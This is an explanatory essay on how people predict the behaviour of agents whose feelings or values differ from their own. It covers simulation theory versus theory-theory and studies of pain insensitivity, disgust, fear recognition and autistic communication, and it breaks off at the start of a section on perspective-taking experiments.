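# Predicting the behaviour of agents whose values or emotional responses we cannot share

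## Simulating another mind, theorising about it, or inferring it from behaviour

Mindreading is the ability to work out what another agent believes, wants or feels, in order to explain or predict what it does. Philosophers and psychologists also call it folk psychology, theory of mind or mentalising. People often do it by imagining themselves in the other's place, which works well enough among people who resemble one another. It works less well when the other agent differs in an important way. Someone may lack a fear that the observer has, or hold sacred something the observer would sell. An animal or a computer program may act through a process that a person would not recognise as deciding. Parole boards, diplomats, intelligence analysts, biologists and AI developers all have to predict such agents. Much of the theory they could draw on comes from a dispute in the philosophy of mind about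 how ordinary people predict each other.

A woman is on a platform at eleven at night, and the railway has just cancelled her train. The next one leaves in ninety minutes, and a taxi home would cost forty pounds. A friend at the other end wants to know when to expect her.

He can predict her choice by simulation, which means running his own mind on imagined versions of her beliefs, wishes and feelings. He imagines himself on the platform, cold and tired, notices that he would pay for the taxi, and expects her to do the same. In theory-based prediction, he reasons from general knowledge without imagining how the cold feels. He might reason that people who want to get home tend to take a taxi if they believe it will get them there at a price they can afford. He might instead remember that she has been in this position twice before and waited both times. He can simply expect her to wait again,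 or he can use what researchers call inverse planning and ask which goals would make those two waits likely. If he concludes that she minds losing forty pounds more than losing sleep, he can also predict what she would do if the fare were ten. Finally, if the railway has found that four in five passengers stranded at that hour wait, he can make a statistical prediction from that figure without thinking about her mind.

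The methods can give different predictions. In this example, imagination and general knowledge point to the taxi, while her record and the railway's figures point to the bench. Simulation requires the friend to have a mind like hers, and theory requires generalisations that are true of her. To use her record, he must have watched her before, and for the railway's figures to apply, she must belong with the passengers counted.

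### How simulation works

In 1986 the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each published a paper arguing that people understand one another largely by simulation. Alvin Goldman became the view's other main defender in 1989. Their opponents hold the theory-theory, the view that people predict one another by applying a body of general knowledge about minds.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates the simulationist account with a man called Frank, who is outside the Central Café, wants a beer and believes that he can buy one there. His decision-making machinery takes in the desire and the belief and produces a decision, and he goes in. An observer across town who does not want a beer imagines wanting one and believing that she is outside a café that sells it. She feeds these pretend states into the machinery that she uses for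 her own decisions. The machinery runs "off-line", meaning that it produces a decision to go in but she does not act on it. She then attributes that decision to Frank. She has to keep her own states from influencing the result. If she dislikes beer, or knows that the café has run out, she must exclude these facts from the simulation, because Frank likes beer and does not know that the café has none.

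Simulationists disagree about whether the observer must look inward at her pretend decision and recognise what kind of state it is before ascribing it to Frank. Goldman thinks she must, and Gordon thinks she need not. Davies (1994) explains in *The Mental Simulation Debate* that Gordon also insists that she simulate being Frank, with Frank's traits, rather than ask what she herself would do outside the café, and that Gordon calls the cruder strategy of making no adjustments for their differences "total projection".

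The great attraction of simulation is how little the simulator needs to know. The usual comparison is with an engineer, who can predict how a plane will behave in a storm either by calculating from aerodynamic theory or by watching a scale model in a wind tunnel. Someone simulating another person uses her own mind as the model. Goldman, quoted by Davies, gives two conditions under which this can work. The process that drives the simulation must be the same as the one that drives the other person, or relevantly similar to it, and both must start from the same or relevantly similar states. If both conditions hold, the simulator and the other person will end up in matching states, even if the simulator has no idea how the process works.

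In an example of Gordon's, someone sitting at home wonders what he would do if he heard footsteps in the basement. He changes that one fact in his imagination and leaves everything else as it is. He does not have to list the relevant considerations (that such a sound would be unlikely without an intruder, that an intruder would be awful), because his ordinary thinking brings them in. A theory would have to spell them out. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, develops this argument. She grants that people know some general truths about minds, such as that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action, but she doubts that anybody has a theory from which to derive what three particular beliefs will lead to, given one particular desire. To find that out, she argues, one has to entertain the thoughts oneself and follow their implications. Attempts to write down a full theory of inference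 and decision have had severe difficulty with background knowledge and exceptions, and a theory-theorist has to suppose that small children have already solved these problems without being aware of it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes several versions of theory-theory. In one, children learn about minds much as scientists learn about the world, by gathering evidence and revising hypotheses. In another, much of that knowledge is innate and held in a specialised mental module. In both versions the knowledge is mostly tacit, like a speaker's knowledge of grammar, so people's inability to state it is only weak evidence against the view. Some predictions do come from rules. Someone who knows that Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, and that he has just found one, can predict that he is happy without imagining being him.

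The main weakness of simulation is that it requires the observer to hold back her own states. Simulationists think that she starts by crediting the other person with whatever she currently thinks and wants herself. This takes little effort and is usually right when the two people are in the same situation. Adjusting for differences takes more effort, and an observer who adjusts too little makes an egocentric error by attributing to the other person the state she would be in herself. Young children clearly make this error in an experiment by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, which Davies describes. A puppet called Maxi puts his chocolate in a box and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to the cupboard. Five-year-olds say that Maxi will look in the box, but children between three and four point to the cupboard, where they know the chocolate is. Adults make a milder version of this error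 when they assume that other people know what they know.

Simulationists count such errors as evidence for their account, since people who imperfectly hold back their own states of mind would make them. But Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, observe that a theory-theorist also needs a default assumption about what other people believe. Suppose that Nichols wants to predict who Stich would think became president if Bill Clinton died. A rule about inference will not help until Nichols decides whether Stich knows that vice-presidents succeed presidents and that Al Gore is the vice-president. The two have never discussed this, so the obvious solution is for Nichols to assume that Stich believes what Nichols believes. Someone who predicted purely by theory would then make egocentric errors too, so the errors alone do not show which method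 a person is using.

### Emotions never felt and values not shared

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, calls this kind of simulation empathic inference. He argues in *Humans in Funny Suits*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, that people would need lifetimes of scientific work to understand a physical system as complex as a human brain but unlike their own. In his account, they can understand one another only because each can configure their own brain to imitate the other's, without understanding how either brain works. This shortcut could evolve because human ancestors only had to model in detail minds much like their own.

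Yudkowsky's essay *Sympathetic Minds*, also on Read the Sequences, uses "empathy" for predicting another mind and "sympathy" for something further, such as hurting when another person hurts. Empathy in this sense does not imply kindness, since a blackmailer needs it to predict how a victim will react but does not need sympathy.

Yudkowsky argues that some minds might feel emotions that no human has felt, or lack emotions that a human would feel, and that people cannot grasp these differences "by putting your brain into the other brain's shoes". Similarly, hearing about an alien that grew up in a universe with four spatial dimensions does not rewire a person's visual cortex to see as the alien sees. Yudkowsky adds that explaining a joke more slowly will not help an alien that has no sense of humour.

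This argument is about mechanism and comes with no experiments. Its conclusion seems hard to avoid when an emotion is entirely foreign to the observer, because she has nothing in her own mind with which to simulate it. Simulating an agent that merely lacks one of her emotions seems easier, because she could try to leave that emotion out. Whether she can leave out her own fear while picturing a cliff edge is a question for psychologists, as is whether people who have lost an emotion can still recognise it in others. The argument rules out only one way of making a prediction, and Yudkowsky says explicitly that empathy is only the human way of predicting other minds. On this view, an artificial system could model a human as it would model anything else, without putting itself in a human state.

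Several decades before the simulation debate, the sociologist Max Weber described a version of this difficulty that concerned values instead of feelings. In a passage from the methodological opening of *Economy and Society*, titled *Definition of Sociology* in one English edition, he writes that observers often cannot completely understand the ultimate ends toward which people act. The more radically those ends differ from the observer's own, the harder it is to understand them "by imaginatively participating in them". For example, people who do not feel the pull of religious and charitable zeal find unusual acts of it hard to understand, as do people who reject the rights of man when they consider the more fanatical believers in that creed.

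Weber's position is milder than Yudkowsky's because he treats the difficulty as a matter of degree and offers fallbacks. An observer who cannot imaginatively share a value may still understand it purely intellectually. If she cannot do that either, she can take the value as given and work out what somebody who held it would do. Weber also thinks she can partly understand emotions stronger than any she could have, and can reason about how they affect a person's choice of means. In his view, putting oneself in the actor's place helps greatly but is not required: "one need not have been Caesar in order to understand Caesar." Weber and Yudkowsky do not really contradict each other on this point, because Weber is discussing stronger forms of an emotion the observer already has, while Yudkowsky is discussing an emotion she does not have at all.

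### The suspension bridge

The best-known objection to simulation theory comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who is quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If a man pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, his answer will depend on how much physics he knows. If he thinks that no bridge can carry more than its own weight, and he pictures a three-ton elephant stepping onto a two-ton bridge, he will picture a collapse. His prediction comes entirely from his beliefs about bridges, and the pretence adds nothing. Dennett asks why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be any different. The pretender still needs knowledge of what he imitates, and that knowledge must be "something like a theory". If he is right, simulation is a kind of theorising.

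Heal and Goldman replied that simulating a person differs from simulating a bridge because the simulator is much like the person being simulated. People are nothing like bridges, so they need a theory of bridges to guide every step of the simulation. But to find out what follows from another person's beliefs, they can run the same kind of process in themselves, even if they don't understand its steps.

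Frank Jackson tried to revive the objection in 1999, arguing that anyone who relies on their likeness to another person must assume that human beings are psychologically similar, and that this assumption is a piece of theory. One answer is that the likeness only has to exist, and the person simulating doesn't need to know about it, just as salt dissolves because of its molecular structure whether or not anyone knows chemistry. This seems right as an account of how a simulation runs, but someone deciding whether to trust the result does need a view about the likeness. An analyst who has imagined herself in a foreign leader's position, for example, has to judge how similar the two of them are, and she can't find that out by running the simulation again.

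Those who give this reply also accept that theory must guide the simulation of any radically different system. Heal illustrates how completely simulation depends on likeness by imagining a person who could unhook her own heart, feed it pretend inputs and read off the output. She could predict how fast another person's heart would beat after three flights of stairs without knowing any physiology, but she would be right only if the two hearts were relevantly alike. When she simulates a mind, she may not notice that the simulation has failed. Heal grants, for the sake of the argument, that a person's feeling of re-creating someone else's thoughts does not settle what process underlies it. A man who imagines being a shark may feel that he is empathising when he is in fact consulting a poor theory of sharks.

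Simulation can fail even when two minds are alike. Heal restricts it to transitions between thoughts that make rational sense given what the thoughts are about. If an observer knows that a friend wants sushi, and that the friend believes a call to a restaurant named Yama Sushi will get some, she can use simulation to predict that the friend will decide to phone. If she knows only that the friend has swallowed a certain drug, she cannot simulate the resulting state, because the drug causes it without giving the friend a reason for anything. To predict that state, she has to know what the drug usually does. She could take the drug herself to find out, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not count that as mental simulation, and it would help only if the drug affected both of them in the same way.

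Heal proposed the restriction partly to deal with experiments that were awkward for simulation theory. In one, the psychologist Ellen Langer sold people lottery tickets and later offered to buy them back. People who had picked their own ticket asked for significantly more than people who had been handed one. Other people watched a videotape of this situation and guessed the seller's price, but those who saw the seller choose a ticket guessed no higher than those who saw the seller receive one. In another study, George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler showed people a mug and asked them to imagine owning it and predict what they would sell it for. When these people were given the mug a few minutes later, they demanded systematically higher prices than they had predicted, so they had failed to simulate even themselves accurately. Heal's explanation is that owning a mug gives nobody a reason to value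 it more, so simulation can't predict the effect.

Stich and Nichols find this too convenient, and complain that Heal uses "rational" for whatever people happen to predict well. They cite a case in which Mr Crane and Mr Tees share a car to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive thirty minutes after their separate flights were due to leave. Crane learns that his plane left on time, while Tees learns that his was late and left five minutes ago. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people about this case, 96 per cent said that Tees would be more upset. They are probably right, although nobody seems to have checked. Yet Tees has no better reason to be upset than Crane has. If his reaction is rational enough to simulate, it is hard to say why the mug owner's is not.

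The complaint is fair, and Stich and Nichols's replacement for Heal's rule is more useful for making predictions. They propose that some mental mechanisms respond to both pretend and real inputs, while others respond only to real ones, and that which are which is an empirical question. Imagining just missing a flight apparently produces something like Tees's annoyance, but imagining owning a mug does not produce an owner's attachment to it. The drug remains a clear case on either account.

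Most philosophers and psychologists now accept that people use both simulation and theory, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evidence does not yet show what role each plays.

### Predicting from assumed rationality

Dennett's account of prediction does not require the observer to resemble the agent. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three strategies. From the physical stance, the observer predicts what a thing will do from its material make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. From the design stance, the observer ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as its makers intended. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. When neither strategy is practical, the observer can use the intentional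 stance.

The observer decides to treat the thing she wants to predict as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose. As a rule of thumb, she credits it with every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. Then she predicts that it will do whatever would further those wants if those beliefs were true. She starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as the facts require. This assumption of rationality is closely related to what philosophers call the principle of charity, the policy of interpreting others as mostly right and mostly reasonable.

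A chess player facing a computer can predict that it will leave her knight alone, because it would lose a rook by taking the knight. She does not need to imagine what losing a rook is like for the computer. Dennett applies this strategy, the intentional stance, to mammals (it helps in designing traps), to birds and fish, and even to clams and thermostats. The abstract of Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) states that the strategy covers any system whose behaviour it predicts, "whatever its innards". Weber had earlier recommended a similar approach to human affairs, proposing that to analyse a panic on the stock exchange, one should first establish what investors would have done if they had been fully rational, and then bring in fear to account for the difference.

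The intentional stance avoids Yudkowsky's limit, but it has weaknesses in how it attributes desires and rationality. On a first pass, the observer attributes a familiar list of desires: survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. Dennett admits that bizarre or self-destructive desires require a special story. Until someone supplies that story, the observer will assume by default that an agent willing to die for a hilltop wants to live. Dennett also advises revising the assumption of rationality downward, which is sound, but he does not specify how far or in which direction, and he expressly sets aside the problems that irrational agents raise. An observer who relies on the stance no longer assumes that the agent feels as she does, but she may still assume that it wants what she wants and reasons as well as she does.

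### Three gaps between observer and agent

It helps to distinguish three ways an agent can differ from the person predicting it, because each needs a different remedy. The woman on the platform is again the example.

Suppose a dark, empty station frightens her friend but not her. He would pay forty pounds to get out of there, so he will expect her to take the taxi. His simulation breaks Goldman's condition about starting states because it includes a fear she does not have. He can correct for this if somebody tells him she is not afraid, but he would be using theory to do so, and he may find it hard to keep his own fear from affecting his prediction.

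Suppose that she is as frightened as he would be but has different values, and has given up cars as a matter of conscience. Once he knows this rule, he can treat it as Weber's given datum without feeling its force, and he will predict her better than he predicts most people. He will go wrong if he doesn't know the rule, or if he mistakes it for a preference that a cold enough night or a cheap enough fare would outweigh.

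Or she may decide in a different way. Suppose that she shares his fear and his values but, instead of weighing her options, just does what she did last time. He can then be right about all her beliefs, wishes and feelings and still predict the wrong action, because her decision process differs from his, which breaks Goldman's other condition. The intentional stance also fails, since it too assumes that she picks the action that best serves her ends. He lacks a correct decision model, meaning an assumption about how an agent gets from its beliefs and goals to its actions, including the mistakes it makes on the way.

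Each of these women waits on the bench for ninety minutes, and each would also have waited on the two earlier occasions that led the friend to conclude that she was careful with money. To tell them apart, he would need to see them in other circumstances. If offered a free taxi, the thrifty woman would probably be tempted and the fearless one might be, but the woman who has given up cars would refuse. She would accept a free seat on a night bus, but the woman who acts from habit would still wait for her train.

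## Reading people who feel differently: pain insensitivity, lost emotions and autism

If people predict one another mostly by simulation, someone who has never had a feeling should be bad at judging when other people have it. The philosophers Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recommend testing how important a faculty is for a task by looking at what happens when it is missing or damaged. People born unable to feel pain make such a test possible, as do people who have lost much of their disgust, or possibly their fear, through brain damage. Research on autism can test the idea in both directions, since autistic and non-autistic people may each find the other hard to read.

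### Judging pain without having felt it

People with congenital insensitivity to pain have a rare hereditary disorder of the small nerve fibres that normally carry pain signals from the body. *Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) compared 12 patients who have this condition with people who feel pain normally. The blogger Neurocritic (2006) reports in *Misery and Empathy* that none of the patients grimaced, pulled away or showed any discomfort when the researchers pricked, pinched and pressed their limbs and faces, or applied temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius.

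The patients then judged other people's pain in three ways. On a questionnaire, they rated from 1 to 10 how much various situations would hurt someone else, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. They judged how much pain different facial expressions showed. They also watched clips from Stupidvideos.com and rated the victims' pain from 1 to 10. In these clips, a skateboarder fell on his back, a boxer badly strained an ankle and a gymnast dropped from the horizontal bar. The clips did not show the victims' faces or include cries of pain.

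The patients rated the questionnaire items and the faces much as the controls did. Their ratings of the clips were significantly lower and varied more from person to person, and the patients also had a weaker aversive response to the clips.

A patient who relied on simulation without correcting for his own insensitivity would have done far worse than this. Nothing on the questionnaire would hurt him, so he would have made the egocentric error of rating every item at the bottom of the scale. The patients must have been using something they had learned. They have heard all their lives that dentists' drills hurt, and the questionnaire names each injury, so they only have to recall how bad people say it is. The clips are harder because a viewer has to see how heavily the skateboarder landed and estimate from that how much it hurt. Other people probably draw on their own experience of falling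 to do this.

Nobody knows how much the skateboarder's fall hurt, so the researchers could compare the patients' estimates only with those of the controls. With 12 patients, they could have missed a small difference on the questionnaire or the faces. But the contrast between the tasks is hard to explain if shared feeling is either essential or useless.

The patients who did best tended to be the more empathic ones. All the participants filled in a scale of emotional empathy, meaning the tendency to feel what other people are feeling. The two groups' scores did not differ, but empathy was strongly related to how much pain people saw in both the faces and the clips among the patients and not among the controls. If emotional people simply gave higher numbers, the controls should have shown the same pattern. More likely, people who feel pain get a rough estimate from their own experience, however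 empathic they are, while the patients have to work the estimate out, and the more empathic ones put more effort into it.

### What the brain scans add

Danziger's next study tested mirroring, which Goldman regards as a second form of simulation that, unlike deliberate imagining, is automatic and usually unconscious. In the early 1990s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neuroscientists in Parma who were recording from single brain cells in macaque monkeys noticed that some cells fired both when a monkey grasped an object and when it watched an experimenter do so. Researchers have since reported similar overlaps in people, including for pain, where some of the same brain regions become active when a person is hurt and when she sees that someone else is.

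If an observer's pain circuits re-create the pain she sees, people who have never felt pain should show little activity in those circuits when they see others in pain. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that Danziger and colleagues scanned 13 such patients and 13 controls while they watched videos of injuries to parts of the body and of faces in pain. Danziger told Science News that the team had expected a huge difference between the groups (*I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*). However, two regions associated with pain, the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, responded in both groups.

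Activity in these regions therefore can't be a replay of pain the observer has felt before. Danziger's team suggest that it reflects how unpleasant the scene is to watch. The same regions also respond to grief and social exclusion, which the patients can suffer like anyone else. A small experiment by Tim Salomons and colleagues, reported by Health Imaging, gives another reason to doubt that these scans detect pain itself. They applied painful stimuli to the hands of two people who feel no pain and four who do. The four rated the pain at 3.2 out of 10 on average and the two felt none, yet the researchers found no significant difference in activity across the regions that usually respond to pain. Six people are too few for a precise comparison, but even two people with normal activity and no pain are enough to show that this activity can occur without pain.

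The groups did differ in other ways. Jarrett reports that stronger activity in the insula and mid-cingulate cortex went with stronger bodily arousal in the controls but not in the patients. Higher empathy scores went with more activity along the midline of the brain only in the patients. People use these midline regions when they take another person's perspective. Danziger calls the patients' way of empathising "far from automatic" and thinks they may relate the injury to emotional pain of their own. The team could not measure the amygdala because nearby bone interferes with the signal, so Danziger does not rule out mirroring there.

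If Danziger is right, the patients still simulate, using grief or rejection as a stand-in for a pain they have never had. This qualifies Yudkowsky's conclusion about unfamiliar emotions, because an observer who lacks another's feeling may still have a similar one. The substitute presumably works better the closer it is to the missing feeling, and an observer who had never suffered in any way would have no substitute for pain.

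### Losing disgust

Brain scans can show that a region is active while someone recognises an emotion, but not that the recognition depends on that region. Goldman and Sripada therefore argued in 2005 from paired deficits, cases in which a person has trouble both producing an emotion and recognising it in other people's faces. Researchers had reported such pairs for fear, disgust and anger. Goldman and Sripada proposed that seeing a disgusted face makes the observer feel faint disgust, which she identifies and attributes to the other person. If she can no longer feel disgust, she loses the means of recognising it. A theory-theorist has less reason to expect the pairing, since a person can know a great deal about disgust without feeling any.

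*Simulation is not enough* (Barlassina, 2012) reviews the evidence on disgust. Wicker and colleagues scanned participants' brains as they watched videos of disgusted faces and then inhaled foul smells, and found that the left anterior insula responded to both. Goldman also cited two patients, NK and B, with extensive insula damage who could not recognise disgusted faces. Barlassina agrees with Goldman about how people read disgust in faces but thinks these patients are poor evidence for it, because nobody properly established that they had lost the emotion. The researchers who studied B relied on everyday dealings with the patient. Those who studied NK used a written questionnaire, which is better at measuring what people know about disgust than what they feel.

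The better evidence comes from Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder that gradually damages the brain. Mitchell and colleagues gave patients vomit-like smells and unpleasant tastes, such as ketchup with yogurt. The patients did not react normally, although their general sense of smell and their ratings of pleasant smells and tastes matched those of a comparison group. Several other teams found that people with Huntington's are bad at recognising disgusted faces, and in some studies this was also true of people who carried the gene but had no symptoms yet. Among such carriers, those whose anterior insula had shrunk more were worse at recognising disgust.

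In 2009 Aviezer and colleagues gave 21 people in the early stages of the disease two versions of the task. In the first, the patients saw faces with no background and chose the emotion from a list of six. They did very badly on disgust, although they could see normally and tell people's faces apart. The researchers then showed them a picture of a man handling a pair of dirty underwear, with his body in a posture of revulsion and his face cut out. The patients recognised disgust in this kind of picture about as well as healthy people did.

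Barlassina argues that they knew dirty underwear disgusts people and inferred that it disgusted this man. They could hardly have mirrored or imagined a disgust they could not feel. Covertly copying the man's posture with their own muscles would not have been enough to identify disgust, Barlassina points out, because no posture is unique to disgust. If the man held a pencil in the same way, he would not look disgusted.

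This explanation requires the patients to know what disgusts people, and they mostly do. When Hayes and colleagues asked for examples of disgusting situations, people with Huntington's gave fewer and milder ones than healthy people did. But they correctly sorted words such as "maggot" and "excrement", and all of them classed a picture of a cockroach crawling over leftover pizza as disgusting. Their mistakes were with pictures of injuries and mutilation, which they called sad or frightening when healthy people called them disgusting. On Barlassina's account, they should also wrongly expect another person who sees a mutilated body to be sad or afraid but not disgusted.

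The scene is also more useful than the face for predicting what someone will do. Barlassina notes that a disgusted face alone shows that a person is disgusted, but not what disgusts them. Someone who can see the underwear can guess that the man will drop it.

Barlassina concludes that people read disgust in faces by simulation and infer it from scenes by theory. The claim about scenes seems right, but the claim about faces is less secure. The insula may do two separate jobs, producing disgust and helping to identify disgusted faces, in which case damage would impair both even if neither depended on the other. The overlap that Wicker and colleagues found does not exclude this, since Danziger's team found pain-related regions responding in people who had never felt pain. Those patients are also a cleaner test of how lacking a feeling affects recognising it in others, because their disorder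 is in the nerves of the body and not in the brain. Pain and disgust may work differently, but the patients read pained faces normally, which they should not have been able to do if a person had to have had a feeling to see it in a face.

### Fear and the eyes

The best-known case involving fear is S.M., a woman with damage to the amygdala, a small structure deep in each half of the brain. In the 1990s researchers found that she had great difficulty recognising fear in faces, although she could recognise other emotions. In *How do we know the minds of others?*, Adolphs (2006) describes the explanation that he and others favoured for a time. On this account, when someone sees a frightened face, the amygdala links it to a bodily state like that of the frightened person. The observer's brain registers this state and uses it to identify the emotion. With her amygdala damaged, S.M. would see the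 face clearly but have no fear of her own to help her recognise the other person's.

Adolphs and colleagues overturned much of this account in *A mechanism for impaired fear recognition after amygdala damage* (2005). They found that S.M. did not look at the eyes when she viewed faces freely. This was true of both happy and frightened faces, but it mattered most for fear because the eyes are the most important feature for identifying it. When they told her to look at the eyes, her recognition of fear became "entirely normal".

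The improvement lasted only for that part of the experiment. When Adolphs and his colleagues later asked her to look at faces again, she went back to her old way of looking and failed to recognise fear. She was unaware that she avoided the eyes or that she was bad at recognising fear, and she did not ask how she was doing.

The instruction enabled S.M. to recognise fear by changing where she looked, without repairing her amygdala or supplying the missing emotion. So her case does not show, as it had seemed to, that a person who cannot feel fear cannot recognise it. Her difficulty was in gathering the evidence, which comes before either simulating another mind or theorising about it. A simulationist can still suppose that once S.M. sees the eyes, she simulates fear using some other part of her brain. That may be true, but anyone who says so gives up the original argument that her simulation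 had broken down.

It is also doubtful that S.M. lacked fear. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions*, a review of this research, notes that she shows a normal range of emotion around other people. Two-week-old monkeys with amygdala damage grimace and scream more than other monkeys in social encounters. About half of the patients reported to have such damage recognise fear normally. The link between not feeling fear and not recognising it is therefore much weaker than it first appeared.

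Adolphs still thinks simulation is probably part of how people recognise emotions. More broadly, he concludes that people learn about other minds largely by seeking information, choosing where to look and what to ask. Someone who misjudges another person's feelings may therefore need better evidence more than a better imagination.

### Misreading between autistic and non-autistic people

The patients described so far have to recognise a feeling they lack, whereas the man predicting his fearless friend on the railway platform has to leave out a feeling that he has and she doesn't. Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety (2009) describe an earlier experiment in which people watched things that would have hurt them but that they knew did not hurt the other person, such as surgery on an anaesthetised part of the body. Watching engaged brain areas involved in distinguishing oneself from others, which fits the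 idea that the viewers were holding back their own reaction. But the viewers knew about the anaesthetic, and it is harder to correct for a difference that nobody has pointed out.

Many researchers have attributed misunderstanding between autistic and non-autistic people to a deficit in autistic people. They found that autistic people had more trouble than others identifying facial emotions, tone of voice, sarcasm and social blunders. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton used the term "double empathy problem" for the idea that the misunderstanding runs both ways. On this view, non-autistic people are also bad at understanding autistic people, and much of the difficulty comes from the mismatch between the two groups. If so, autistic people should get on better with one another than we would expect if they had a general social deficit.

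*Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (Crompton, Ropar and colleagues, 2020) lists several studies in which non-autistic people misread autistic people. Edey and colleagues found that non-autistic people struggled to identify autistic people's mental states, and Sheppard and colleagues found the same for facial expressions. Heasman and Gillespie found that non-autistic people overestimated how egocentric autistic people were. There is also evidence that autistic people are better than non-autistic people at detecting other autistic people's intentions.

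Differences in how people talk could produce such errors. Wilks, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, point out that autistic people may speak more directly and literally, which non-autistic people may find rude. Autistic listeners also tend to give less feedback while others talk. A non-autistic speaker who would go quiet only if she were bored will assume that a quiet listener is bored. This is an egocentric error, but it is about how people show their feelings, and the listener may be as interested as she would be.

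To test Milton's idea, Crompton and colleagues ran something like the children's game of Telephone. They put 72 adults into nine chains of eight people. Three chains were entirely autistic, three were entirely non-autistic, and three alternated between the two. A researcher read the first person in each chain a story about a bear's surreal adventure, which contained 30 details to be scored, and each person then retold it to the next. Averaged over all positions, participants in the autistic chains passed on 13.0 details and those in the non-autistic chains 12.4, a difference that was not significant. The average in the mixed chains was significantly lower, at 8.9. People in the mixed chains also reported less rapport with the person who had told them the story than those in the other chains.

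The autistic chains did as well as the non-autistic ones, which counts against the view that autistic people communicate badly with everyone. The result for the mixed chains is weaker than it looks. Crompton and colleagues write that these chains lost details faster, but their regression figures imply that a non-autistic chain lost about 2.2 details at each step and a mixed chain only about 1.6. On the fitted lines, the mixed chains started about five and a half details behind at the first telling and were only about one and a half behind by the eighth.

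Every mixed chain began with a non-autistic person, so the early gap depends heavily on three people. Crompton and colleagues suggest that these first tellers may have been anxious about talking to an autistic partner or may have simplified the story on purpose. They could also have had poor memories. When the researchers rescored each chain as a percentage of what its first member had passed on, the mixed chains still had the lowest average, at 52 per cent, compared with 59 for the non-autistic chains and 64 for the autistic ones. The first tellers therefore may not explain the whole difference, but three chains of each kind are a small sample to generalise from.

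The same team then ran a much larger version, with 311 participants, in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. *Information sharing between and within autistic and non-autistic adults* (Crompton, Dodd and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. The researchers used both factual and fictional stories, and told only some participants about their partners' diagnoses. In results published in 2025, they found no difference between autistic, non-autistic and mixed chains in how much of the story people passed on.

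The University of Edinburgh's *Study sheds light on how autistic people communicate* presents this as confirming the smaller study. The autistic chains did again perform as well as the non-autistic ones, but the mixed chains did not repeat their poor performance, which had been the main experimental evidence that a mismatch disrupts communication. The team's summary, the Salvesen Mindroom Research Centre's *Diversity in Social Intelligence Replication Project*, acknowledges that the result "contrasts with prior findings" and suggests that a more diverse sample and small changes in method may explain it.

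The effect also did not appear in a second task from the same project. Wilks and colleagues had 310 adults, 154 of them autistic, pass on instructions for twisting a 24-piece puzzle into the shape of a dog. There were 54 chains, 18 of each kind, and this time half of the mixed chains began with an autistic person. The mixed chains did not do worse, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Wilks and colleagues suggest that a mismatch may matter less when a task depends less on language. But the mixed chains also did no worse in the larger story experiment, which did depend on language. The simplest explanation is that the 2020 effect was at least partly due to chance in a small sample.

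The larger study did find that mixed pairs had lower rapport, according to Edinburgh Neuroscience's *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025). People who knew their partner's diagnosis had better rapport than people who did not. Mixing may lower rapport more for autistic people than for non-autistic people. When groups in the same project spent five minutes building a tower together, autistic participants reported lower rapport with non-autistic people, while non-autistic participants reported about the same rapport with either group, according to the Salvesen Mindroom Research Centre.

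None of these chains tested mindreading directly. A person can repeat a story about a bear accurately without knowing how the teller feels, and Crompton's team deliberately chose a story with no social content. The failure to replicate therefore doesn't affect the support for Milton's central claim, which comes from studies in which non-autistic people tried to read autistic people's faces and mental states. But it does undermine the stronger claim that the mismatch generally stops information from getting across.

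### When a shared feeling matters

Shared feeling seems to matter most when someone has to judge by eye how strongly another person feels, without knowing how that person reacted. Danziger's patients had to do this when they watched the film clips, but they did about as well as anyone when they could see a pained face or read a description of the injury. People with Huntington's could work out that a man was disgusted once they saw what he was holding. Their difficulty recognising disgusted faces is the best remaining evidence that some recognition requires the feeling itself, though damage to the insula could explain it without any simulation.

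Someone forecasting a reaction has no facial expression to read, because the reaction has not happened yet. If the event is familiar, such as having a tooth drilled, she can rely on what people have said about it, even if she has never felt anything like it. If the event is new, or if the forecast depends on how bad it will be, she is more likely to fall back on her own feelings, which will mislead her to the extent that they differ from the other person's.

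## Experiments on putting oneself in another person's place

People who misread others are often told to put themselves in the other person's shoes. Psychologists call this perspective taking, or deliberately imagining a situation from another person's point of view. The advice amounts to telling people to simulate the other person. If it is good advice, people who follow it should judge others more accurately than people who don't.

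As Eyal, Steffel and Epley point out in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), most earlier experiments measured only how perspective taking affects the person doing it. She tends to report more empathy, see herself as more like the other person, and rely less on stereotypes. Few experiments had tested whether she also understands the other person better, which requires comparing her answers with what that person really thinks or feels.

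### Twenty-five experiments

Eyal and colleagues first asked 336 people online to predict whether trying to put oneself in another person's place would improve performance on a test. Each person read about one test, such as naming the emotion in a photograph or guessing a partner's taste in films. About 68 per cent expected the perspective takers to do better, 16 per cent expected people who received no special instructions to do better, and 16 per cent expected no difference.

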